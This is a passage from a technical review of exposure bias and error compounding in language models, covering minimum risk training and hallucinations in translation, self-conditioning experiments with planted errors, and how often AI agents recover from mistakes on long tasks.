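On medical text, minimum risk training made no difference to BLEU, and only 1% to 2% of the likelihood-trained models' translations were hallucinations. On the other subjects, it raised BLEU by 0.5 to 0.8 points and removed up to a fifth of the hallucinations. Given the German for "We found him", one likelihood-trained model wrote "Do not pass it", while a model trained with minimum risk training wrote "We have found it". A German–Romansh model trained on legal text and tested on blogs gained 0.7 BLEU points from minimum risk training with label smoothing, but only 0.1 without label smoothing.

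Label smoothing alone gave a BLEU score a point higher than minimum risk training alone, but produced slightly more hallucinations. Minimum risk training therefore seems to reduce hallucinations specifically, rather than make translations slightly better in every way.

To find out why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the models gave to each token of the correct translation and of "distractors", unrelated sentences of the same length from the medical test set. The likelihood-trained model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only in the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities were similar, so once the model had started on the wrong sentence, continuing it would be about as probable as continuing the correct one. Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability at later positions.

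This comparison has a weakness, because the distractors were medical sentences and the correct translations were not. Medical phrases would be easier for the model to continue, whatever the source sentence. But Wang and Sennrich saw a similar trend when the correct translations were medical too, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. On medical text, the first few correct tokens had a much larger lead, which would explain why the model rarely started a hallucination there.

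The same idea explains an old puzzle in translation, where searching harder for a probable sentence can make the result worse. A beam search that keeps 50 partial translations is more likely to retain the start of a sentence unrelated to the source than one that keeps only the best. If the later tokens of that unrelated sentence are easy to predict, it may be the most probable candidate overall. With label smoothing, widening the beam from 1 to 50 raised the hallucination rate from 27% to 39% after likelihood training, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

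Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias contributes to hallucinations. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't change the prefixes while keeping the objective the same. A hallucination has a BLEU score close to 0, so minimum risk training would discourage it even if the model's reliance on its prefix did no harm. There may have been more hallucinations to discourage during training than the test on medical text, the kind used for training, suggests. The likelihood-trained models seldom hallucinated in that test, but it used beam search, which produces better translations than the random sampling used to generate training candidates.

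The claim about reliance on the prefix is also uncertain. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examines hallucinations caused by small changes to the source sentence. The models relied slightly more on the source when producing these hallucinations than when translating the unchanged sentences. A model can evidently hallucinate without neglecting its source, though hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects may arise differently.

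### Did the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, raised a third possibility, that the gains came from neither the prefixes nor the reward. Training a German–English model with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU increased its score from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every output a reward of 1 instead, regardless of quality, increased the score almost as much, to 30.72.

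A constant reward contains no information, and its updates cancel out on average, as a baseline's do. But they needn't cancel in a short training run. Suppose a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.9. Nine times out of ten it samples that token, and the token's log-odds get an update of +0.1. One time in ten it samples the other token, and the update is −0.9. The average is 0, but if the model samples only once or twice after a given prefix, usually only the increase occurs. Likely tokens then become more likely whether or not they are right, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They argued that this can raise BLEU by itself, as lowering the temperature does.

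They also doubted that these methods could correct serious errors. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, REINFORCE made the best token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. In their translation model, when the correct token wasn't the model's first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Sampling from the model rarely produces such a token, so training rarely rewards it.

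Choshen and colleagues also proved that the usual version of minimum risk training, which renormalizes the probabilities over the sample, doesn't maximize the expected reward. In their example, with one parameter and three possible outputs, the best value of the parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. The expected reward is only slightly lower as a result, at about 0.560 instead of 0.563. The proof removes a theoretical guarantee but doesn't show that the method works badly in practice.

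Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They suspected that the informative reward had looked useless because the model had little left to learn from it. They therefore rewarded two models for translating TED talks. One had already trained on those talks, and the other had trained on a different collection of text. These are their BLEU scores on new talks:

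| Further training | Model trained on talks | Model trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Teacher forcing on the talks | – | 29.38 |

For the model already trained on the talks, no method gained much, so a constant reward could easily look as good as an informative one. For the other model, informative rewards added up to 6.7 points and the constant reward added nothing. The constant reward also made that model's output more peaked than any other method did, so peakiness can't explain the gains. Subtracting the average reward helped because it let training make the model's worse translations less likely.

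This convincingly answers the claim that rewards don't matter, but it doesn't establish that exposure bias was the problem. A model trained on its own prefixes with a constant reward gains nothing, but that doesn't rule out exposure bias either, because a model can't learn how to continue from a flawed prefix if every continuation earns the same reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that wide beams did less damage after reinforcement learning, which agrees with Wang and Sennrich's result. But when the model had been trained on other text and the subject was unfamiliar, plain teacher forcing on the talks worked better than the methods that trained the model on its own prefixes. Teacher forcing did have the advantage of using the reference translations themselves, while the other methods used only scores.

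### A later comparison

In *Recovery Should Never Deviate from Ground Truth*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on MIXER, minimum risk training and several versions of scheduled sampling. They used transformers of about 60 million parameters, and 2.6 to 2.9 million sentence pairs for each language pair.

He, Sun and colleagues first tried to measure exposure bias by prefix switching. They gave each model the first part of the correct translation, at every possible length, and scored only the part that the model added. This often ranked the methods differently from normal translation. On German–English, TeaForN, which trains a model to predict several steps ahead, had the best score with correct prefixes (41.77) and the worst without them (27.25). They concluded that prefix switching may be unreliable. That doesn't quite follow, because exposure bias is itself a difference between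 how well a model does on correct prefixes and on its own, so a method that reduced it could well change the ranking. But the differences between methods were mostly well under a point, so the rankings are weak evidence either way.

In their other test, wherever the model's first choice differed from the reference, they added that wrong token to a correct prefix and checked whether the model's next choice matched the next reference token. On German–English, the teacher-forced model's first choice was wrong at about 32% of positions. After such a mistake, its next choice was also wrong in roughly 88% of cases, and minimum risk training barely changed this.

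The 88% figure doesn't by itself show severe compounding, because the test has the same flaw as scheduled sampling. After a mistake, the next reference token may no longer fit. Mistakes also tend to occur in sentences that are hard to translate, where the next token would be hard to predict even after a correct prefix.

The ordinary BLEU scores are easier to interpret:

| Test | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER | Minimum risk |
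|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, news | 27.57 | 27.78 | 27.84 | 27.41 |
| Russian–English, news | 30.15 | 30.44 | 30.03 | 30.39 |
| English–Russian, news | 15.87 | 16.78 | 17.65 | 17.15 |
| German–English, medical | 25.75 | 26.17 | 26.62 | 26.36 |
| Russian–English, biomedical | 34.94 | 35.66 | 35.66 | 35.39 |

Both sequence-level methods gained 0.4 to 0.9 points on medical text, which the models hadn't been trained for. On news translated into English, their scores changed by less than 0.3 points. The larger gains on medical text match Wang and Sennrich's pattern, although the largest gains of all were on English–Russian news. He, Sun and colleagues ran each sequence-level method only once, because one pass through the data took 10 to 14 hours on ten graphics processors, compared with half an hour for the token-level methods.

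Scheduled sampling raised scores on the medical tests by 0.4 and 0.7 points without using BLEU as a reward. A better objective can't explain those gains, so they fit the exposure-bias account better than any result from the reward comparisons. They also fit Schmidt's view that such methods act as regularizers, since a regularized model should cope better with unfamiliar text regardless of what its prefix contains.

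## Do current models make more mistakes after seeing their own?

Several recent language models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains mistakes that appear to be theirs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, called this self-conditioning. They found it even in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. This may not be exposure bias, because much of the evidence suggests that models continue in the style of the flawed text, as a good imitator of human text would, rather than becoming confused by unfamiliar text.

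### A task that is hard only because it is long

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. For example, if the user named "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies were 88 and then 57.

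Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were tested without being allowed to write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had difficulty keeping a total up to date while doing both.

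That result doesn't show that mistakes cause more mistakes, because a model with a constant accuracy of 95% per turn would do just as badly. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, which checks whether each reply correctly updates the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. For example, if the model replies 58 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 25, a reply of 83 counts as correct. Each mistake counts against only one turn, however long the wrong total persists, so turn accuracy falls only if the model makes new mistakes more often. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

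### Planting errors in the history

In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and collects more errors at the same time, and either could lower accuracy. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. When none are wrong, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer context. When they raise the share of wrong replies at the same turn, any further drop comes from the errors. The 2019 prefix-swapping experiments by He and colleagues used similar logic, but here every turn has one right answer, so the test needs no oracle.

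After 100 turns with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate than at the start, though larger models lost less accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. Planted errors lowered accuracy at turn 100 in both large and small models, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues write in one caption that scale increases self-conditioning, but in the main text they claim only that scale doesn't reduce it.

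In contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each reply, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong.

A weakness of this test is that planted errors may not resemble a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models trained to correct planted errors were much worse at correcting their own. The difference is probably small in the running sum, because any error is just a wrong number, but it could matter more in a long proof or program.

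### Failed agents

For evidence from more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, looking for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until it could no longer recover. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

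These are shares of failed runs, not of all runs, and they depend on judgments about what caused each failure. Nobody reran the tasks with the early mistake removed. An agent may also repeat a bad search because it can't generate a better one, in which case removing the first one from its history wouldn't help.

### Removing the errors

Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept the running sum correct. Limiting the view suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It also shortens the context, so the removal of old errors may not explain the whole gain.

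Asking models to recheck their previous total in every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies in ordinary chats with a one-sentence summary, and the next reply was often as good as with the full history, or better. Summarizing can hurt agents, which depend more on a record of what they have done. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that summarizing the history made Qwen3-8B loop more often on one benchmark, repeating an action it had already taken and getting the same result. The loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3%.

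Rewriting the history can do harm too. In the running sum, the history is all there is, so correcting it removes the error completely. An agent's mistake also changes something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through a task such as filling in a weekly plan, just after they had entered a wrong value. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then took over with different versions of the history:

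| What the history contained | Remaining entries the new model got right |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| The record rewritten to show the correct value, with the plan still wrong | 44% |
| The original record plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original record plus a note that explained the error and gave the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten record made the entry look finished, which may be why the new model left the wrong value in place. The two edits also differed in that the note came from the user, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own action. But both contained the same correct value, which helped only when the mistake was also visible in the history.

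### Why did thinking help?

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking protected the Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to produce whatever usually comes next. The other possible reason is that the chat format removes the reasoning from earlier turns, leaving the model with its old totals but not the working behind them, so it has to reason afresh each turn. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

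The other experiments by Sinha and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working still self-conditioned, but they hadn't had Qwen3's training for thinking, and their old working stayed in the context. It had to be kept because the models stopped reasoning when the earlier turns showed no working.

Cleaner tests would change one thing at a time. Researchers could put faulty reasoning back into the earlier turns of a Qwen3 thinking model. If accuracy then fell as errors increased, leaving that reasoning out must have been protecting the model. They could also compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same histories with all reasoning removed. The model might stop reasoning in the version from before reinforcement learning, as Gemma 3 did, so they would have to force it to start reasoning, for example by supplying the first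 few words.

Existing evidence on the training explanation suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning isn't enough. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, trained three small models on questions about people's beliefs and intentions. They then tested them on SocialIQA, a different set of questions about social situations, after inserting three wrong answers as the model's own earlier replies:

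| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36.2% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 54.4% | 62.5% |

Only Gemma gained from ordinary training, but all three models did better when the training prompts also contained wrong answers. On logical reasoning questions, neither kind of training helped Qwen3-4B. Training with these planted errors also didn't reliably improve later attempts after the models' own mistakes. These results don't rule out the training explanation, because models such as Qwen3 go through much more extensive reinforcement learning than this.

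*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing earlier reasoning, though without planting errors. The models used software tools over several turns, and the researchers deleted the reasoning from previous turns but kept the actions and results. The success rates of three Qwen3 models changed little, and the largest change was a rise from 34.4% to 37.4%. Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Deleting old reasoning is therefore not a general cure, and the Qwen3 models seem to make little use of their old reasoning. But most of the deleted reasoning may have been sound, so the result doesn't show how these models would react to faulty reasoning.

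### Reasoning models with a wrong solution in view

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, came closer to that case. They gave reasoning models a problem together with one or two incorrect solutions, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new answer. These are the results on problems from two mathematics competitions:

| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
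|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Errors in its context can therefore still mislead Qwen3-32B, even when it reasons. The drafts contained a worked solution, which supports the idea that removing old reasoning protected the model in the running sum. But the tasks also differ in that the wrong draft answers the question the model has to solve, whereas the wrong totals in the running sum answered earlier questions. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) also reports that Qwen3 models rely mainly on the last line of reasoning, and that a wrong conclusion there often overrides the evidence. Wrong conclusions may do the most damage when they concern the current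 question.

The drafts came from a fixed group of models, so the tested model hadn't always written them. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy gradually declined. Majority voting among independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less accuracy than the smaller models. That may reflect better resistance to errors, but the test was also easier for them. Cheng and colleagues used only 13 problems from AIME and 21 from HMMT, chosen because the best open models sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. A model that can solve a problem easily should find it easier to reject a bad solution. Ability alone may not be enough to resist errors, though. In tests on smaller models, Nam and colleagues found that a model's initial accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of its accuracy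 after it had seen wrong answers.

Nam and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about shapes. When a wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, accuracy fell by 37% on average. For questions a model always got right, they used a random number from 0 to 100 as the earlier answer. Huang and colleagues found related problems in GPT-5.2 in ordinary conversation. They used another model to look for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and it flagged 14% of GPT-5.2's responses. In one case, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new program kept a setting that made sense only for the old one.

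These studies show that newer models can be vulnerable to errors in their context. None of them repeats the running-sum test, though, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models' error rate rises over 100 turns.

### Is this exposure bias?

Sinha and colleagues describe exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of tokens. In both cases a model's errors lead to more errors, but the causes could differ. The original argument for exposure bias was that a model does badly after its own mistakes because training never showed it such text. Self-conditioning could instead happen because the model has learned that text containing mistakes often goes on to contain more, and continues it accordingly.

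Suppose a model has learned from ledgers by two kinds of bookkeeper. Careful ones wrote 90% of the ledgers and got 1% of their lines wrong. Careless ones wrote the other 10% and got 30% of their lines wrong. If the model imitates them perfectly, its first line is wrong 3.9% of the time. After a wrong first line, there is a 77% chance that the writer is careless, so the model gets the second line wrong 23% of the time. After ten correct lines, its error rate is 1.1%.

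This model would show strong self-conditioning in a test with planted errors, but it has no exposure bias in the strict sense, because its ledgers have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The EB-C measure from He et al., which compares a model's probabilities with the true ones, would show no error.

The example also shows that self-conditioning doesn't have to make the average error rate grow. When the perfect imitator runs freely, some of its ledgers are full of mistakes and most have very few, but the error rate averaged across ledgers is 3.9% on every line. In Sinha and colleagues' ordinary runs, accuracy fell over time. Faithful imitation of these bookkeepers can't explain that fall, so something else must contribute, such as the length of the context or an imperfect model.

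Larger models should be less affected if the problem is unfamiliar text, because they usually generalize better, but at least as affected if the problem is faithful continuation, because they are better at picking up patterns in their context. The running-sum results for non-thinking models favor the continuation account. Sinha and colleagues likewise compare self-conditioning to the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

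In two studies, models also tended to copy the mistakes they were shown. If unfamiliar text had only confused them, they should have made all sorts of errors. Nam and colleagues planted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that got the question wrong would repeat the planted answer a third of the time if it picked at random among the three wrong options. After two planted replies, seven small models repeated it in 45% to 87% of their wrong answers, and after ten, in 75% to 99%. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. The models' new solutions shared more structure with the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

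Ordinary-looking text can also cause mistakes. In *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a speech model name the emotion in a recording after telling it which emotion it had supposedly heard before. Accuracy was 72.5% without a previous label and 30.4% with one, averaged over six possible labels, five of them wrong. The model adopted 71% of the wrong labels. Each was a single common word that the model might well have produced itself, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the effect. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from exposure bias because the previous label changes the interpretation of unchanged audio. That distinction seems weak, since Bengio and colleagues' speech recognizer also mislabeled sounds after its own wrong labels.

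Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had described something similar in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number was prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then justified it with a false claim. Shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% as wrong and GPT-4 87%. Yet after a wrong "no", the models gave a reason for it, which is what normally follows a "no".

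Huang and colleagues took 96 responses in which GPT-5.2 had carried over something from earlier replies, and replaced those replies with unrelated encyclopedia passages of the same length. The flagged problems disappeared in every case, which rules out length as their cause. The result is weaker evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause. The passages were a much stranger history than a normal chat, but the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and the replacement had removed those replies. The responses might have become worse in ways the judge wasn't checking.

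Faithful continuation doesn't explain some results well. Cheng and colleagues also told open-weight models that the draft was wrong. In writing, people usually follow a solution labeled as wrong with a better one, so a perfect imitator should do the same. The models still did much worse on most of the tests than they did without the draft.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found that a model can start making mistakes even when no error is planted in its context. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered them as it went. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps, but when irrelevant text appeared before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs. The first mistake in each run had no earlier error to continue, so the irrelevant text must have caused it, whether through its content, its length or the way it broke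 up the pattern.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would count those later steps as correct, because the model kept adding 1. The experiment therefore shows that an old error persisted, not that the model made more new ones. When an exact reminder of the true count came before every record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The reminder also prevented numbering mistakes when the irrelevant text was present, while neutral text of the same length didn't.

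A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but the count later went wrong again in 4 of those 8. Late in the task, the model had also made more mistakes in recognizing records it had seen before. That increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the history, so self-conditioning can't be the whole reason for it. However, this check included few late mistakes.

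The right remedy depends on the cause. If flawed text is unfamiliar to the model, training on its own mistakes should help, and so might a larger model or more varied data. If the model is faithfully continuing flawed text, better imitation of the same data will preserve the problem. Developers would have to change what the model learns to do after a mistake, for example by rewarding correct answers, or keep the mistake from misleading it, as Serval's reminders did. Nam and colleagues' training with planted errors provides both practice on flawed text and a reward for departing from it, so we can't tell from its success which was needed. Wu and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to teach correction by supervised training. The models' own errors differed from the ones in training, and even when a model identified its mistake, it often repeated it.

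## What does this mean for agents that work through long tasks?

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. This would happen even if one mistake never led to another, because a longer task has more places to go wrong. Exposure bias adds to the problem if it makes an agent worse at recovering from its mistakes. In studies of real agents, recovery varies greatly between tasks and depends heavily on whether something in the environment reveals the mistake. Exposure bias probably accounts for a minority of agent failures, though nobody has measured the share directly.

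### The constant-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that autoregressive models can't handle long outputs. In a 2023 talk, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the answer is still correct is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign of the models could fix the problem.

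The formula also gives the longest task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate. Let p = 1 − e be the probability of getting one step right, and s the success rate we want. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
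| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the agent's longest task ten times longer, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to make this point. Tasks must be much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. Whatever the accuracy per step, the task length at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50% success, and the length at 99% success is about a seventieth.

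None of this requires exposure bias. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, as they would be if every prefix were free of errors. It also assumes that the agent never corrects anything, so a single error fails the task regardless of what follows. Exposure bias affects what happens after the first error, which the formula leaves out. In the first section's example, the chance of writing 100 tokens without an error is 37% whether the model recovers at once or never does.

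The weak premise is that a model can't correct its mistakes. A model can retract a false statement in the next sentence, and an agent can debug a program it got wrong. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If every wrong token made the task fail, the agent's error rate would have to be about one in 144,000 tokens. More plausibly, the agent makes many more mistakes than that, and most of them are harmless or get fixed.

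### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve that predicts the success rate from the time people needed. The horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

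METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

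These time horizon estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

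If agents failed at a constant rate, their chance of failure per hour of human work would be 13% with a 5-hour horizon and 1.7% with a 40-hour horizon. Models improved by roughly that much in a year while still generating one token at a time, which counts against LeCun's claim that they needed a redesign.

However, horizons are much shorter on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from an index of general ability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some requests inside a company may be vague or impossible, which would make 80% hard to reach at any length. METR's new tasks include some that need judgment. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according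 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If a program can grade a task, an agent can often check its own work on it. Benchmarks made of such tasks may therefore overstate how well agents recover from their mistakes on other tasks.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate fits METR's original data well. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

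METR's results for individual tasks don't fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. Under that model, with a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should complete a 90-minute task 63% of the time and a three-hour task 40% of the time. METR normally runs each task six times, so GPT-5 should succeed on all six runs for about 7% of 90-minute tasks and fail on all six for about 5% of three-hour tasks. On tasks between those lengths, it actually succeeded on every run for about a third and failed on every run for another third.

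Much of the failure depends on which task the agent gets. Suppose that each hour of work has a 25% chance of containing something the agent can't do. It will finish 75% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 32% of four-hour tasks. The success rate falls exponentially with task length, as Ord describes, even though the task alone determines whether a run succeeds and no error leads to another.

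The failure rate isn't constant over all task lengths either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a particular relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the failure rate were constant, difficulty would rise clearly over that range, and an agent that completes 97% of three-minute tasks would complete only 74% of 30-minute ones. A half-life is still a useful summary of an agent's results, but we can't infer from it whether mistakes compound.

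### A model with recovery

A small change to the constant-error model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent on the right path has a 2% chance of leaving it at each step. Once off the path, it has a fixed chance of getting back at each step. The table gives the probability that it is on the path after a given number of steps:

| Steps | No recovery | 5% chance of recovery per step | 50% chance of recovery per step |
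|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 72% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 71% | 96% |

Without recovery, this is LeCun's formula. With recovery, the probability stops falling once agents return to the path as often as they leave it. If x is the share of time off the path and r is the chance of recovery, the two flows balance when 0.02 × (1 − x) = r × x, so

x = 0.02/(0.02 + r)

This is 4% when r is 0.5 and 29% when r is 0.05. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so halving the chance of recovery has the same long-run effect as doubling the chance of a mistake.

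Exposure bias would mainly lower the recovery rate r, because training on expert recordings gives an agent little practice at recovering from mistakes. Self-conditioning could also raise the 2% error rate, because a mistake may stay in the agent's context even after the agent fixes it.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose one mistake in ten is permanent and the agent has a 50% chance at each step of recovering from any other. Its chance of finishing then falls exponentially again, but with a half-life of about 360 steps instead of 34. An agent that repairs nearly all its mistakes can therefore still show an exponential decline like the one Ord found, with a half-life that depends on how often it makes mistakes it can't repair.

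### What agents do after a mistake

Human labels on real runs give some idea of these rates. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks on a command line, supplied 1,851 of the runs, and SWE-bench, where they fix reported problems in real software, supplied 565. The other 102 were biological data analyses. The TerminalBench and SWE-bench runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

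Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had, and that led away from any path to a solution. The agent recovered, meaning it still solved the task, in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. In 38.5% it never noticed the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on regardless, for example by issuing new commands or declaring the task finished.

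The 30.5% average depends on the mix of tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the runs came from TerminalBench, where recovery was much rarer than on SWE-bench. The definition also leaves out small slips that never threatened the solution, which are probably the ones agents fix most easily.

For the two larger benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues also had a label for every step, so they could calculate how often one wrong step followed another:

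| | Software (SWE-bench) | Computer use (TerminalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

The first two rows fit the form of the two-state model. After a wrong step, a software agent returns to a correct one 60% of the time, and a computer-use agent 42% of the time. If these rates stayed the same throughout a run, the share of wrong steps would level off at about 5% for the software agent and 11% for the computer-use agent, instead of continuing to rise as each error made later steps worse.

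An agent can take a correct step while the task is still off course. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct by itself. For example, an agent can write a good report based on the wrong data, or competently finish a program whose design can't work. Agents return to sensible behavior much more easily than to a solvable situation. The self-recovery tests by He and colleagues had a similar limit, since they measured only a return to normal prose.

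### Why one error predicts the next

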